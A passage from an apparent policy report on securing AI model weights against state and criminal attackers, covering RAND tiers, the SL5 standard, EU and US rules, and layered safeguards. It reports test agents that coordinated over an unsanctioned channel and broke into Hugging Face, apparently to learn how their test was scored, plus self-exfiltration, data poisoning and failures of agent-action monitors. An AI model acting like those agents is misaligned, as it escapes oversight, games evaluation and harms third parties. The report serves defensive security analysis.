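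A victim that does notice an attack may not tell the public. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but the public did not learn of it until the following year. After Anthropic's July disclosure, a member of Congress asked how often the company's internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environments in the past year. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter that the company's reply did not address the question. The letter concerns AI models rather than foreign spies, but in both cases outsiders depend on the company's willingness to answer.

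The absence of public cases is weak evidence that states have not carried out major thefts from AI companies. If states had carried out three since 2023, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the chance that none would be public would be 0.9³, or about 73%. With ten thefts, it would be about 35%.

The 2025 espionage campaign was unusually visible because the hackers sent their instructions to Claude, where Anthropic could read them. If they had run an open-weight model on their own servers, Anthropic would have seen nothing. As open-weight models improve, AI companies will probably see a smaller share of what states do with AI.

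Victims also have a reason to overstate an attacker's sophistication, because they look less careless if they blame a foreign government. Some of the attacks that companies attribute to states may therefore be the work of less sophisticated attackers.

### What AI makes cheaper

RAND published its categories in 2024, when attackers who needed more skill usually had to hire someone who had it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them with no human involved, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

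Either ability would let a person with no hacking skill launch an expert-level attack. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had these abilities, but its preliminary results were too strong to rule them out. The person would also have to get past Astra's safeguards, so those safeguards help separate the lower tiers from the higher ones, at least until open-weight models become as capable.

It's harder to establish what unskilled people achieve in practice. The researchers in the Hacktron case were professionals who could tell which of Claude's ideas were worth pursuing, so their success is better evidence that AI speeds up skilled attackers. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, instead reads the case as a sign that AI is reducing the skill needed for sophisticated hacking.

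The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are more relevant to beginners, because no human hacker guided the models into those organizations. A beginner with the same models and no safeguards would have had access to the same ability. But the biology trials showed that people don't always get a model to do everything it can. A similar trial for hacking would give beginners a realistic target and compare their results with those of a model working alone.

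AI is also making software flaws easier to find, which undermines one of RAND's assumptions. At the prices RAND reported, an OC2 attacker could afford one zero-day at most. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used Claude to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Many of these flaws may be useless to an attacker. But if a weak attacker with a similar model could find even ten usable ones, the two independent layers that RAND recommends at SL3 would offer much less protection than they did in 2024.

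AI may make labor cheaper too. An OC4 operation has a budget of $10 million and up to 100 people working for a year, which is roughly 200,000 hours at $50 an hour. If AI agents could do comparable work for $5 an hour (an invented figure), the same hours would cost $1 million, which a criminal gang in OC3 can afford.

The time between finding a flaw and confirming a working attack has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to about ten hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. RAND SL1, the most basic level, calls for software updates within about two weeks. That schedule was usually fast enough when attackers needed months, but it leaves a company exposed for almost the full two weeks if they need only ten hours.

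Some security professionals think it won't matter much if AI makes flaws easier to find. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that his field had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities and already had a pile it hadn't fixed. On this view, attackers had more openings than they needed before AI arrived. That is probably true of a badly maintained hospital network, but it is less convincing for an AI company that fixes known flaws quickly, because an attacker then needs new ones.

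Attackers also don't always need the best models. OpenAI warned in its April 2026 plan that mid-tier systems can already give criminals a meaningful advantage, and that attackers spread their work across several models, accounts and platforms. A strong safeguard on Astra would do little to stop a criminal who only needs a more convincing phishing email, which a weaker model could write.

### What AI does not supply

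AI could help an attacker plan a physical intrusion, but a person with a reason to be there would still have to carry it out. Whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI had to get past the building's entrance, reach the television in the conference room and come back without attracting attention. Planting a malicious USB device or opening a server cabinet also requires someone on site.

AI helps with only part of recruiting an insider. It can search for employees with debts or grievances and write the first message. Lindner points out that hackers can use existing AI tools to impersonate an employee's boss or an IT worker, so tricking employees is getting easier. But to knowingly commit a crime, an employee has to believe that the payment will arrive and that the recruiter can keep a secret. A large budget and a government's backing probably help with both. Getting a spy hired can also take months,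 even with AI.

Legal cover may be the most lasting advantage that states have. A team working for its own government can fail many times and keep trying, while a criminal leaves the police more clues with each attempt. AI agents could add to the criminal's risk by making more attempts, which usually set off more alarms. Cathedral's agents set off Anthropic's monitoring even though professionals ran them.

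States will use AI too, so the gap between tiers will not necessarily close as weaker attackers improve. A government with its own data centers could run far more AI agents than a gang could, and combine what they find with intercepted communications and information from human spies. Attackers in the lower and middle tiers are approaching the capabilities the top tier had in 2024, but the top tier is also improving.

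RAND's categories still work here because they grade operations rather than actors. Three criminals whose AI agents do the work of 100 expert hackers would belong in OC4 for remote attacks, but still in OC3 or lower for bribery and burglary. A company that excludes states from its threat model should check whether it has also unintentionally excluded criminals who can now hack like a state. Google's Security Level 2+ and Anthropic's ASL-3 both cover criminals, so each company would need to test those protections against people using the best available AI, and repeat the tests as models improve.

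### Agents and assumptions outside the tiers

Some attackers don't fit any of the human tiers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. Their number was close to the 1,000 people in RAND's top category, but they had no state behind them, no budget of their own and no human who wanted the attack to happen. They also started inside a company's systems, where identity checks and account bans don't apply. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). For attackers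 of this kind, a developer learns more by asking what the agents can reach, whether they can coordinate and how quickly someone can stop them than by assigning them a tier.

AI can also undermine an assumption that several security levels share, which is that their encryption is sound. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Encryption protects logins, stored weights and the connections between servers, so layers that look independent may all rely on the same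 algorithm. If that algorithm failed, a company could lose protection at several levels at once without any attacker becoming richer or more skilled. States would probably benefit first, because they can intercept encrypted traffic at scale and store it until they can read it. But if somebody published a practical method, much weaker attackers could use it too.

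## Can an AI company withstand a state?

In 2024, RAND judged that AI companies could not yet reach RAND SL5, its security level for defending against top-priority state operations, without help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about how much protection a company needs against states and whether any amount would be enough.

Public evidence can't settle this disagreement, but the answer greatly affects what security a company should buy. If RAND SL3 is enough against every attacker, as some of the experts thought, everything above it is unnecessary. If no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, as others thought, even RAND SL5 won't keep the weights safe, and a company can at most make the theft slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

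### A standard for the highest level

The most detailed plan for reaching RAND SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. Its participants include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The group published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It wants companies to have the option of reaching RAND SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to need no more than six months to reach it once they decide to.

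Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's OC5 category, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. Besides protecting the weights, their standard covers sabotage, research secrets, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models.

The standard is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that many high-security organizations already use. An organization that follows the catalog can therefore see what RAND SL5 would add. Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It also has separate requirements for buildings, based on the US rules for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets.

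A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The draft is uneven because ten of its 43 controls mostly refer companies to existing federal guidance on supply chains.

Thiergart and colleagues started with facilities, hardware and the workforce because these take the longest to change. For example, they want shielded cabinets around the machines that process the weights, to reduce the power of escaping radio signals to a ten-billionth, and similar protection built into the walls and the power supply. A company that needs this protection within six months can't easily add it to a finished data center.

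### Four controls and the attacks they answer

The standard's main defense against remote theft is a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network that contains the weights and the machines that run them, all in a single building. It sits inside a larger company network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so even attackers who take over all its software can't copy the weights out quickly.

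Thiergart and colleagues leave open how low the limit should be. The choice is difficult because the limit must also let useful work out. Suppose AI models doing research in the enclave write a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 4 megabytes. A limit that let all of this through would also let a thief take a one-terabyte model in about three days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less text, for example by removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If 99% of the text stayed inside, the limit could be a hundred times lower, and the theft would take over nine months. It would still take only about a month if a tenth of the weights were enough to be useful, as RAND advises companies to assume.

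A state might also tamper with the devices that encrypt traffic between a company's sites. The standard therefore requires each connection to use two such devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If one has a hidden backdoor or another flaw, the other should still protect the traffic, unless the weakness is in an encryption algorithm that both use. After the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, companies should probably check for that kind of shared weakness too.

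Another group of controls protects against attackers who have taken over the server that houses an AI chip. The chip has to control its own memory, block the server from accessing sensitive data and run only code the company has approved. In March 2026, commercial chips didn't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor for some protection, and manufacturers' threat models left out physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a company that wants them in 2028 has to negotiate with its suppliers well before then.

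The standard guards against bribed or planted employees by limiting who can be alone with the equipment. Only staff at the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times, so a spy would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. But a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting is good enough for RAND SL5.

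They also acknowledge that secure buildings and background checks would not stop a state from planting malicious material in the data a company uses to train its models. Current methods can't reliably detect this when the attacker is sophisticated. The standard requires companies to isolate and screen all outside data and to invest in better detection, but a company could do all of that and still miss the attack.

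### Will it be ready in time?

The contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed doesn't imply endorsement, and they don't name any company that has adopted the standard. Some of the people who would have to implement the standard helped write it, which is encouraging but far from a commitment to adopt it.

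The timetable may also be too slow. The standard is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028, before most or all of the target period. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, also describes RAND SL5 as unlikely to arrive before automated research unless companies change course.

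### Where companies stand now

Estimates of companies' current security mostly come from outsiders or unnamed sources. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing RAND SL2 and moving toward SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, though Thiergart was already working with people from the industry as co-leader of the Task Force.

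The Financial Times similarly reported in December 2026 that two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not verify the report.

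Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint, since an outsider can't easily see who can read the weights or how well the alarms work. But Faisal notes that Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new zero-days from its scope. Excluding those insiders probably puts the company slightly below RAND SL3. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also acknowledges that the company must improve its security "quickly and dramatically".

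The two estimates are eighteen months apart and differ only slightly. Companies may have improved a lot in that time without reaching the next level, because RAND's levels are far apart. The estimates also come from different people, so comparing them is a poor way to measure progress.

Data centers may limit a company's ability to withstand a state. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that new data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in an undated essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, arguing that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operations. Defending the model is hard because the company also needs to run it, which it couldn't do if the weights were locked in a vault.

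Companies have recently done more to guard against human spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works.

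Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so. Some of them may only want the salary. But RAND's specific measures against planted employees start only at RAND SL4, so a company at RAND SL3 could lack protection against something Anthropic already faces.

### Should companies aim to stop states?

The case for trying to withstand a state is much stronger for a model that can do AI research than for an ordinary chatbot. A stolen chatbot would soon be outdated, but a state could use a stolen automated researcher to build better models. On this view, a company shouldn't train or run such a model until it can protect the model from states. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry but hasn't committed to doing it alone.

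If China had equally good models, it would have less reason to steal American ones, but Thiergart argues that it would have more reason to sabotage them. Once AI does most of the research, a company that lost a few weeks to corrupted training runs might never catch up. This is fairly speculative, since nobody knows how long a recovery would take, but it means security against states could still matter after the American lead is gone.

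The main drawback of the SL5 Standard is that it would slow research. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and every program needs testing and approval before it runs there. These rules would also slow some safety research, because interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need direct access to the weights.

A company also couldn't sell access to a model from a network with no outside connections. RAND's 2024 report assumed that customers would use the models online, but Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to earn more from the research their best models do internally than from selling access to them. If they are wrong, a company that wanted RAND SL5 would have to give up a lot of revenue or sell a less capable model.

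Government security methods are also hard for AI companies to adopt. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site. Thiergart thinks that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, that many essential technical staff aren't US citizens, and that strict separation between research teams would reduce productivity too much.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Nevo estimates that highly secure, government-owned data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, while IAPS reports that American operators already plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centers.

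No company wants to take on these burdens alone, which is also why Anthropic won't commit to pausing by itself. Nevo applies similar reasoning to security spending and adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concludes that governments should require companies to do more (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). RAND has outlined several ways to hold every company to the same rules, including government-enforced standards and an industry group that certifies its members.

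Competition is a good explanation for why a company doesn't adopt RAND SL5 today, but a weaker excuse for not preparing. Nevo and the Task Force both want companies to have the buildings, chips and trained staff ready before they are needed. This would cost money without slowing research much. It will be harder for a company to switch the protections on later, while its competitors keep working at full speed. If it hasn't decided in advance what would make it switch, it will be under a lot of pressure to wait.

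### A file that people use every day

Even with every protection switched on, a company might not be able to keep its model weights safe for years. The weights have to be unencrypted inside the chips whenever the model runs, engineers have to repair the machines, and researchers have to get results out. A patient attacker can try to exploit each of these needs and only has to succeed once.

More than one state may also try. An 80% chance of withstanding one state's top-priority operation for two years would be excellent, but the chance of withstanding three such operations, if they are independent, is only about 51%.

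States may also benefit from a model without stealing it. According to a 2026 advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. A copy trained on another model's answers may be worse than the original, but securing the weights doesn't prevent this kind of copying while the developer sells access to the model.

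The alternative is to plan for theft, which RAND considered important but left out of its 2024 report. A company that can't stop a state should evaluate each new model as if that state will get a copy, and decide on that basis whether to train it. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company could give defenders early access so that they can fix the worst ones. Google makes a somewhat similar argument that society can adapt to the theft of a model that helps with cyberattacks. For a model that could help design new biological weapons, there may be no comparable fix, and the company might have to delay building it.

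A company that plans for theft still needs security, because defenders need time to prepare, and a plan that starts when somebody notices a theft is useless if nobody notices it.

### What partial protection buys

Security that can't reliably stop a state can still use up the state's resources. A company at RAND SL4 should stop most OC4 operations, so a state that wanted the company's model weights might have to use one of the few OC5 operations it can run each year. A leading AI company could well be worth one of those operations, but the state would have to give up another important target.

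Delaying a theft is valuable because models lose their lead quickly. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that is right, a state that needs an extra year to steal a model may end up with little more than it could have downloaded. Delay helps less if the attacker stays inside the network and takes the next model too. It also helps less if the attacker wants the model for automated research, because a year's use could matter long after the model is outdated.

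More layers also give the company more chances to notice an intruder. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of revealing the attack. With the two independent layers at RAND SL3, the chance of at least one alarm is 19%, and with the eight at RAND SL5 it is 57%. The real advantage is probably smaller, since a team that can evade one alarm may know how to evade others. Detecting a theft won't bring back weights already stolen, but the company can close the route before the next model is ready, and its government can warn likely victims or retaliate.

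A state may respond to better security by choosing an easier target. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this concern about American nuclear laboratories that share data with companies and universities. As the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target their partners. An AI company has similar weak points in its cloud providers and contractors, so it has to hold them to its own security standards wherever they can access the weights.

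If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches RAND SL4, a state can steal from either of the other two. The first company has protected its own investment, but the state can still get the capability unless the other two also improve their security.

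## Which attackers do laws and official codes require companies to plan for?

The main AI rules in the European Union, California and New York don't set a tier of attacker that companies must plan for. The EU comes closest, because companies that follow its official code of practice have to name the attackers they defend against. California and New York require companies to publish how they protect their model weights, but not which attackers they protect them from.

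### The EU Code: the company names its attackers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter say in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

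Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), each company defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". It must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

The Code seems to require a company to plan for any state it expects to attack it, though it doesn't mention states here. OpenAI has reportedly hired people from the CIA to guard against foreign spies, so it would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

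The Code requires background checks on anyone who has or might obtain access to unreleased weights. Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, it doesn't divide insiders by their access. A company could run the checks and still leave these people out of its security goal, but it would have to justify that interpretation to the regulator. The Code's insider measures also cover AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work.

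Besides the goal, the Code lists security measures, including a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encryption of at least 256 bits, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as its models improve.

The list spans several RAND levels. Multifactor login belongs to SL1, background checks to SL3, and confidential computing and integrity tests to SL4. A company that adopted the whole list still wouldn't know which attackers it could stop. The Code cites RAND's 2024 report on model weights only as an example of relevant guidance. Companies must describe how far their measures align with such guidance, but they don't have to reach a particular level.

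The Code exempts a model from its security duties if anyone can download the weights of at least one more capable model. This exception is narrower than Google's, which can apply when a competitor has a similar model with equally weak security.

For misuse, the Code requires a company to describe scenarios in which its model could cause severe harm. The company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who would misuse it in those scenarios. For example, if a scenario involves a criminal group that can build tools around a model, testing the model only through a plain chat window isn't enough. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the Code doesn't specify how skilled the adversary is.

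### Who sees the Security Goal

The company describes its Security Goal in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. It sends the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The company normally has to submit the report by the time the model goes on the market and, for its most capable models, update it at least every six months unless little has changed.

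The public may see much less than the AI Office does. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code, but the document doesn't specify which outside attackers the company's security should stop. OpenAI could still be following the Code, because the Security Goal belongs in the report to the AI Office.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission was due to start enforcing them only on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. A company that doesn't sign the Code can show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, so it may never have to write a Security Goal.

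### California and New York: the company publishes its practices

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary of the law.

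That phrase covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service, so a company can't tell from it which attackers to plan for. A developer could describe its encryption and login rules without saying whether they would stop a criminal gang. The developer has to update its framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It can redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

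New York's RAISE Act has the same wording about weights. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

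The version that New York's legislature first passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections and forbade the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A court could have used that standard to decide that a company had not planned for strong enough attackers. The amendment replaced it with duties to publish and report.

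The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a gang stole the weights of two companies, one that had promised to keep out organized criminals and another that had promised "industry-leading protection", the state would have a much clearer case against the first. The act therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about attackers, although $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

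The act also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a state quietly copied a model and kept it for research, the theft would probably hurt nobody, at least at first. The company then wouldn't have to report it, even though this type of theft is the hardest to learn about in any other way.

New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes misuse involving "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition specifies the level of help and harm but not the skill of the person receiving the help, so a company can decide whether to test with novices or trained scientists.

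New York may be able to fix some of this without a new law. The office that will administer the act can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably ask each company which attackers its security is meant to stop.

### What a regulator can check

These rules combine three designs, and each lets a regulator check something different.

| Design | Example | What a regulator can check | What remains unknown |
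|---|---|---|---|
| Name the attacker | The EU Code's Security Goal | Whether the company's measures and tests suit the attacker it named | Whether the measures would work in a real attack |
| List the measures | The EU Code's security appendix | Whether each measure is in place | Which attackers the measures would stop together |
| Require disclosure | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whether the company published a framework and follows it | Whether the framework is good enough |

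Older industries have tried similar designs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. The study couldn't determine which design produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated organizations perform. It did find good evidence that regulators shouldn't rely on what organizations report about themselves.

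Health care regulators initially relied mostly on self-assessment. When they began auditing a sample of organizations, they found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. US Defense Department contractors also certified their own cybersecurity, but the department's auditors found in 2019 that some didn't use multifactor login. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts.

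AI regulators could avoid the staffing shortage that health regulators had. The health privacy law covers more than a million organizations, and at one point only 60 investigators enforced it, or one for every 16,000-plus organizations. If only 5 to 15 AI companies need oversight, a small team could visit all of them every year.

The chemical industry's rules defined 18 results that high-risk sites had to achieve, such as deterring theft, and let each site choose how. This flexibility was useful because the sites differed so much. For example, Mitch and colleagues say that if a university stores dangerous chemicals in a building, controlling access to that building makes more sense than fencing the campus. Each site wrote a security plan, and government inspectors decided whether it was adequate.

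But the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and the program's legal authority expired in 2023. An AI rule that described attackers in detail would go out of date much faster, since AI is changing what a small group of hackers can do.

Listing measures avoids arguments about what is adequate, but checks on compliance can still fail. Companies that handle payment cards follow a detailed industry standard, and some of the automated scanners used to certify them missed known flaws. A security expert also told Mitch and colleagues that organizations may tick off a list and assume they are secure.

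### A federal rule that names states

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that lets agencies set and enforce security standards for companies. Mitch and colleagues sketch one possible version, a hypothetical regime called SAFE-AI that would sort developers into three tiers by the computing power used to train their models. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against state attackers.

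One suggested requirement is that a company must prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, stealing or tampering with its model weights. A footnote adds that such standards would aim for roughly RAND SL3 and SL4. These two goals conflict, because SL4 isn't meant to stop every state operation. A company could spend heavily to reach SL4, still have a state steal its weights, and be in breach of the requirement.

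A fairer rule would specify which operations a company must withstand, such as "most OC4 operations". Regulators could then penalize weak preparation without treating every successful theft as proof of it.

Compliance with SAFE-AI would be much easier to verify than compliance with the state laws. Government hackers would test companies' defenses, inspectors would compare security plans with actual practice, and companies would report unauthorized access within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. For the worst violations, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue.

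Mitch and colleagues outline a separate scheme for models that the government uses. A model that analyzes secret intelligence would need the equivalent of RAND SL5. No company is known to have reached that level, so the government would have to wait, help build the necessary facilities or accept weaker security.

### The nuclear industry's official attacker

The EU Code lets each company specify which attackers it plans for, but in the American nuclear industry the government specifies them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's operator must be able to withstand.

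The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) public regulations describe well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may attack at several points at once, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider. The regulations also cover vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers confidential. A 2005 law requires it to evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years, including with mock attacks. If a plant doesn't meet its requirements, the NRC can suspend or revoke the operator's license.

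Another NRC regulation limits the operator's duty by exempting it from designing protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. A utility has to hire guards who can fight off a small armed group, but it doesn't have to buy missile defenses. Defending the plant against a foreign military is the government's responsibility.

### Dividing the duty for AI

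A similar division for AI might make companies responsible for stopping attackers up to OC3, and the government responsible for OC4 and OC5. This would make clear which defenses companies should build and who is to blame when an attack succeeds. At present, companies such as Anthropic exclude states from their threat models, but no government is required to defend against the attackers they exclude.

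The government would need to give companies practical help. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about threats, testing companies' defenses and giving them access to government programs for vetting staff. For OC5, the government might also have to provide secure buildings.

The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. A foreign attack on a reactor would be an act of war, so the threat of retaliation does much to deter one. States steal secrets from companies in peacetime and rarely face a comparable response. Soldiers can also reinforce a power plant during an attack, whereas a company may not notice a theft until the weights are gone. The government would therefore have to do most of its part in advance, inside the company's own systems. Some companies might not want intelligence agencies in their systems, particularly if they have foreign customers.

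The dividing line should also depend on an attacker's resources rather than on whether they work for a state. Investigators often can't tell, and a company would have an incentive to claim that they do. Under a rule based on RAND's categories, a company would be held responsible for a cheap, simple attack even if a foreign government had ordered it.

AI rules could handle secrecy the way nuclear rules do, by publishing an outline of the attacker and keeping the details confidential. Publishing every detail would show attackers how much force is enough, but if the government published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had chosen a weak attacker to save companies money. A sophistication label such as "OC3" could be public because it gives away very little. However, the many engineers who aren't US citizens might not be allowed to read the confidential part of a standard they have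 to implement.

Verification is harder. A mock assault on a power plant can be fairly realistic, but a realistic OC4 operation could take 100 people working for a year and cost up to $10 million. Testing 15 companies this way would require 1,500 people and up to $150 million a year. The EU Code's drafters asked for 100 people in the AI Office's entire safety unit, enough for one such team. Regulators could reduce the cost by starting testers with a stolen login or access to the internal network, and by testing each layer of defense separately. Regulators would then learn whether the inner defenses work, but not how likely an attacker is to reach them.

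Any division of responsibility between companies and governments would also have to work across borders. The EU can require an American company to state which attackers it plans for, but it can't vet the company's staff in California or defend its data centers in Texas. If European rules left states' top-priority attacks for "the government" to handle, Europeans would be relying on the US government to protect those sites.

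## How should a claim of layered defense be stated when only the lower tiers are covered?

Most leading AI developers rely on defense in depth, which means using several protective layers so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. Bengio and colleagues describe a typical set in which developers train the model to resist misuse, put filters around it, and monitor its use after release. They compare the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but few holes should go through the whole stack.

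A developer can truthfully claim to have layered defenses without specifying which attackers they stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on the attacker, so a developer whose layers stop only the lower tiers has to word its claim carefully.

### When layers multiply

Suppose a chatbot is protected by refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each layer lets through 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful attempts get past all three.

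Layers are independent if an attempt that beats one is no more likely than any other to beat the next. Layers often aren't independent, because the attempts that get past the first filter probably include the best-disguised ones, and a request that looks innocent to one filter may well look innocent to another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer lets through, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

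share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two layers each let through 10% of attempts. If their failures are uncorrelated, 1% of attempts get past both. Correlation raises that share by 9 percentage points times the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 lets 4.6% through. At a correlation of 1, the share is 10% and the second layer adds nothing.

Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an airliner that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison works for a worn part, which stops one engine, but contaminated fuel can stop both. Similarly, someone who steals a model's weights escapes every filter on the developer's servers at once, and so does a contractor whose account has the filters switched off.

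Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in ordinary software, using programs that people had written separately to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models have this problem too. The paper also describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the reliability gain that independence would have given.

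Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in the checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. An AI checker paired with a set of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the prediction for independent errors.

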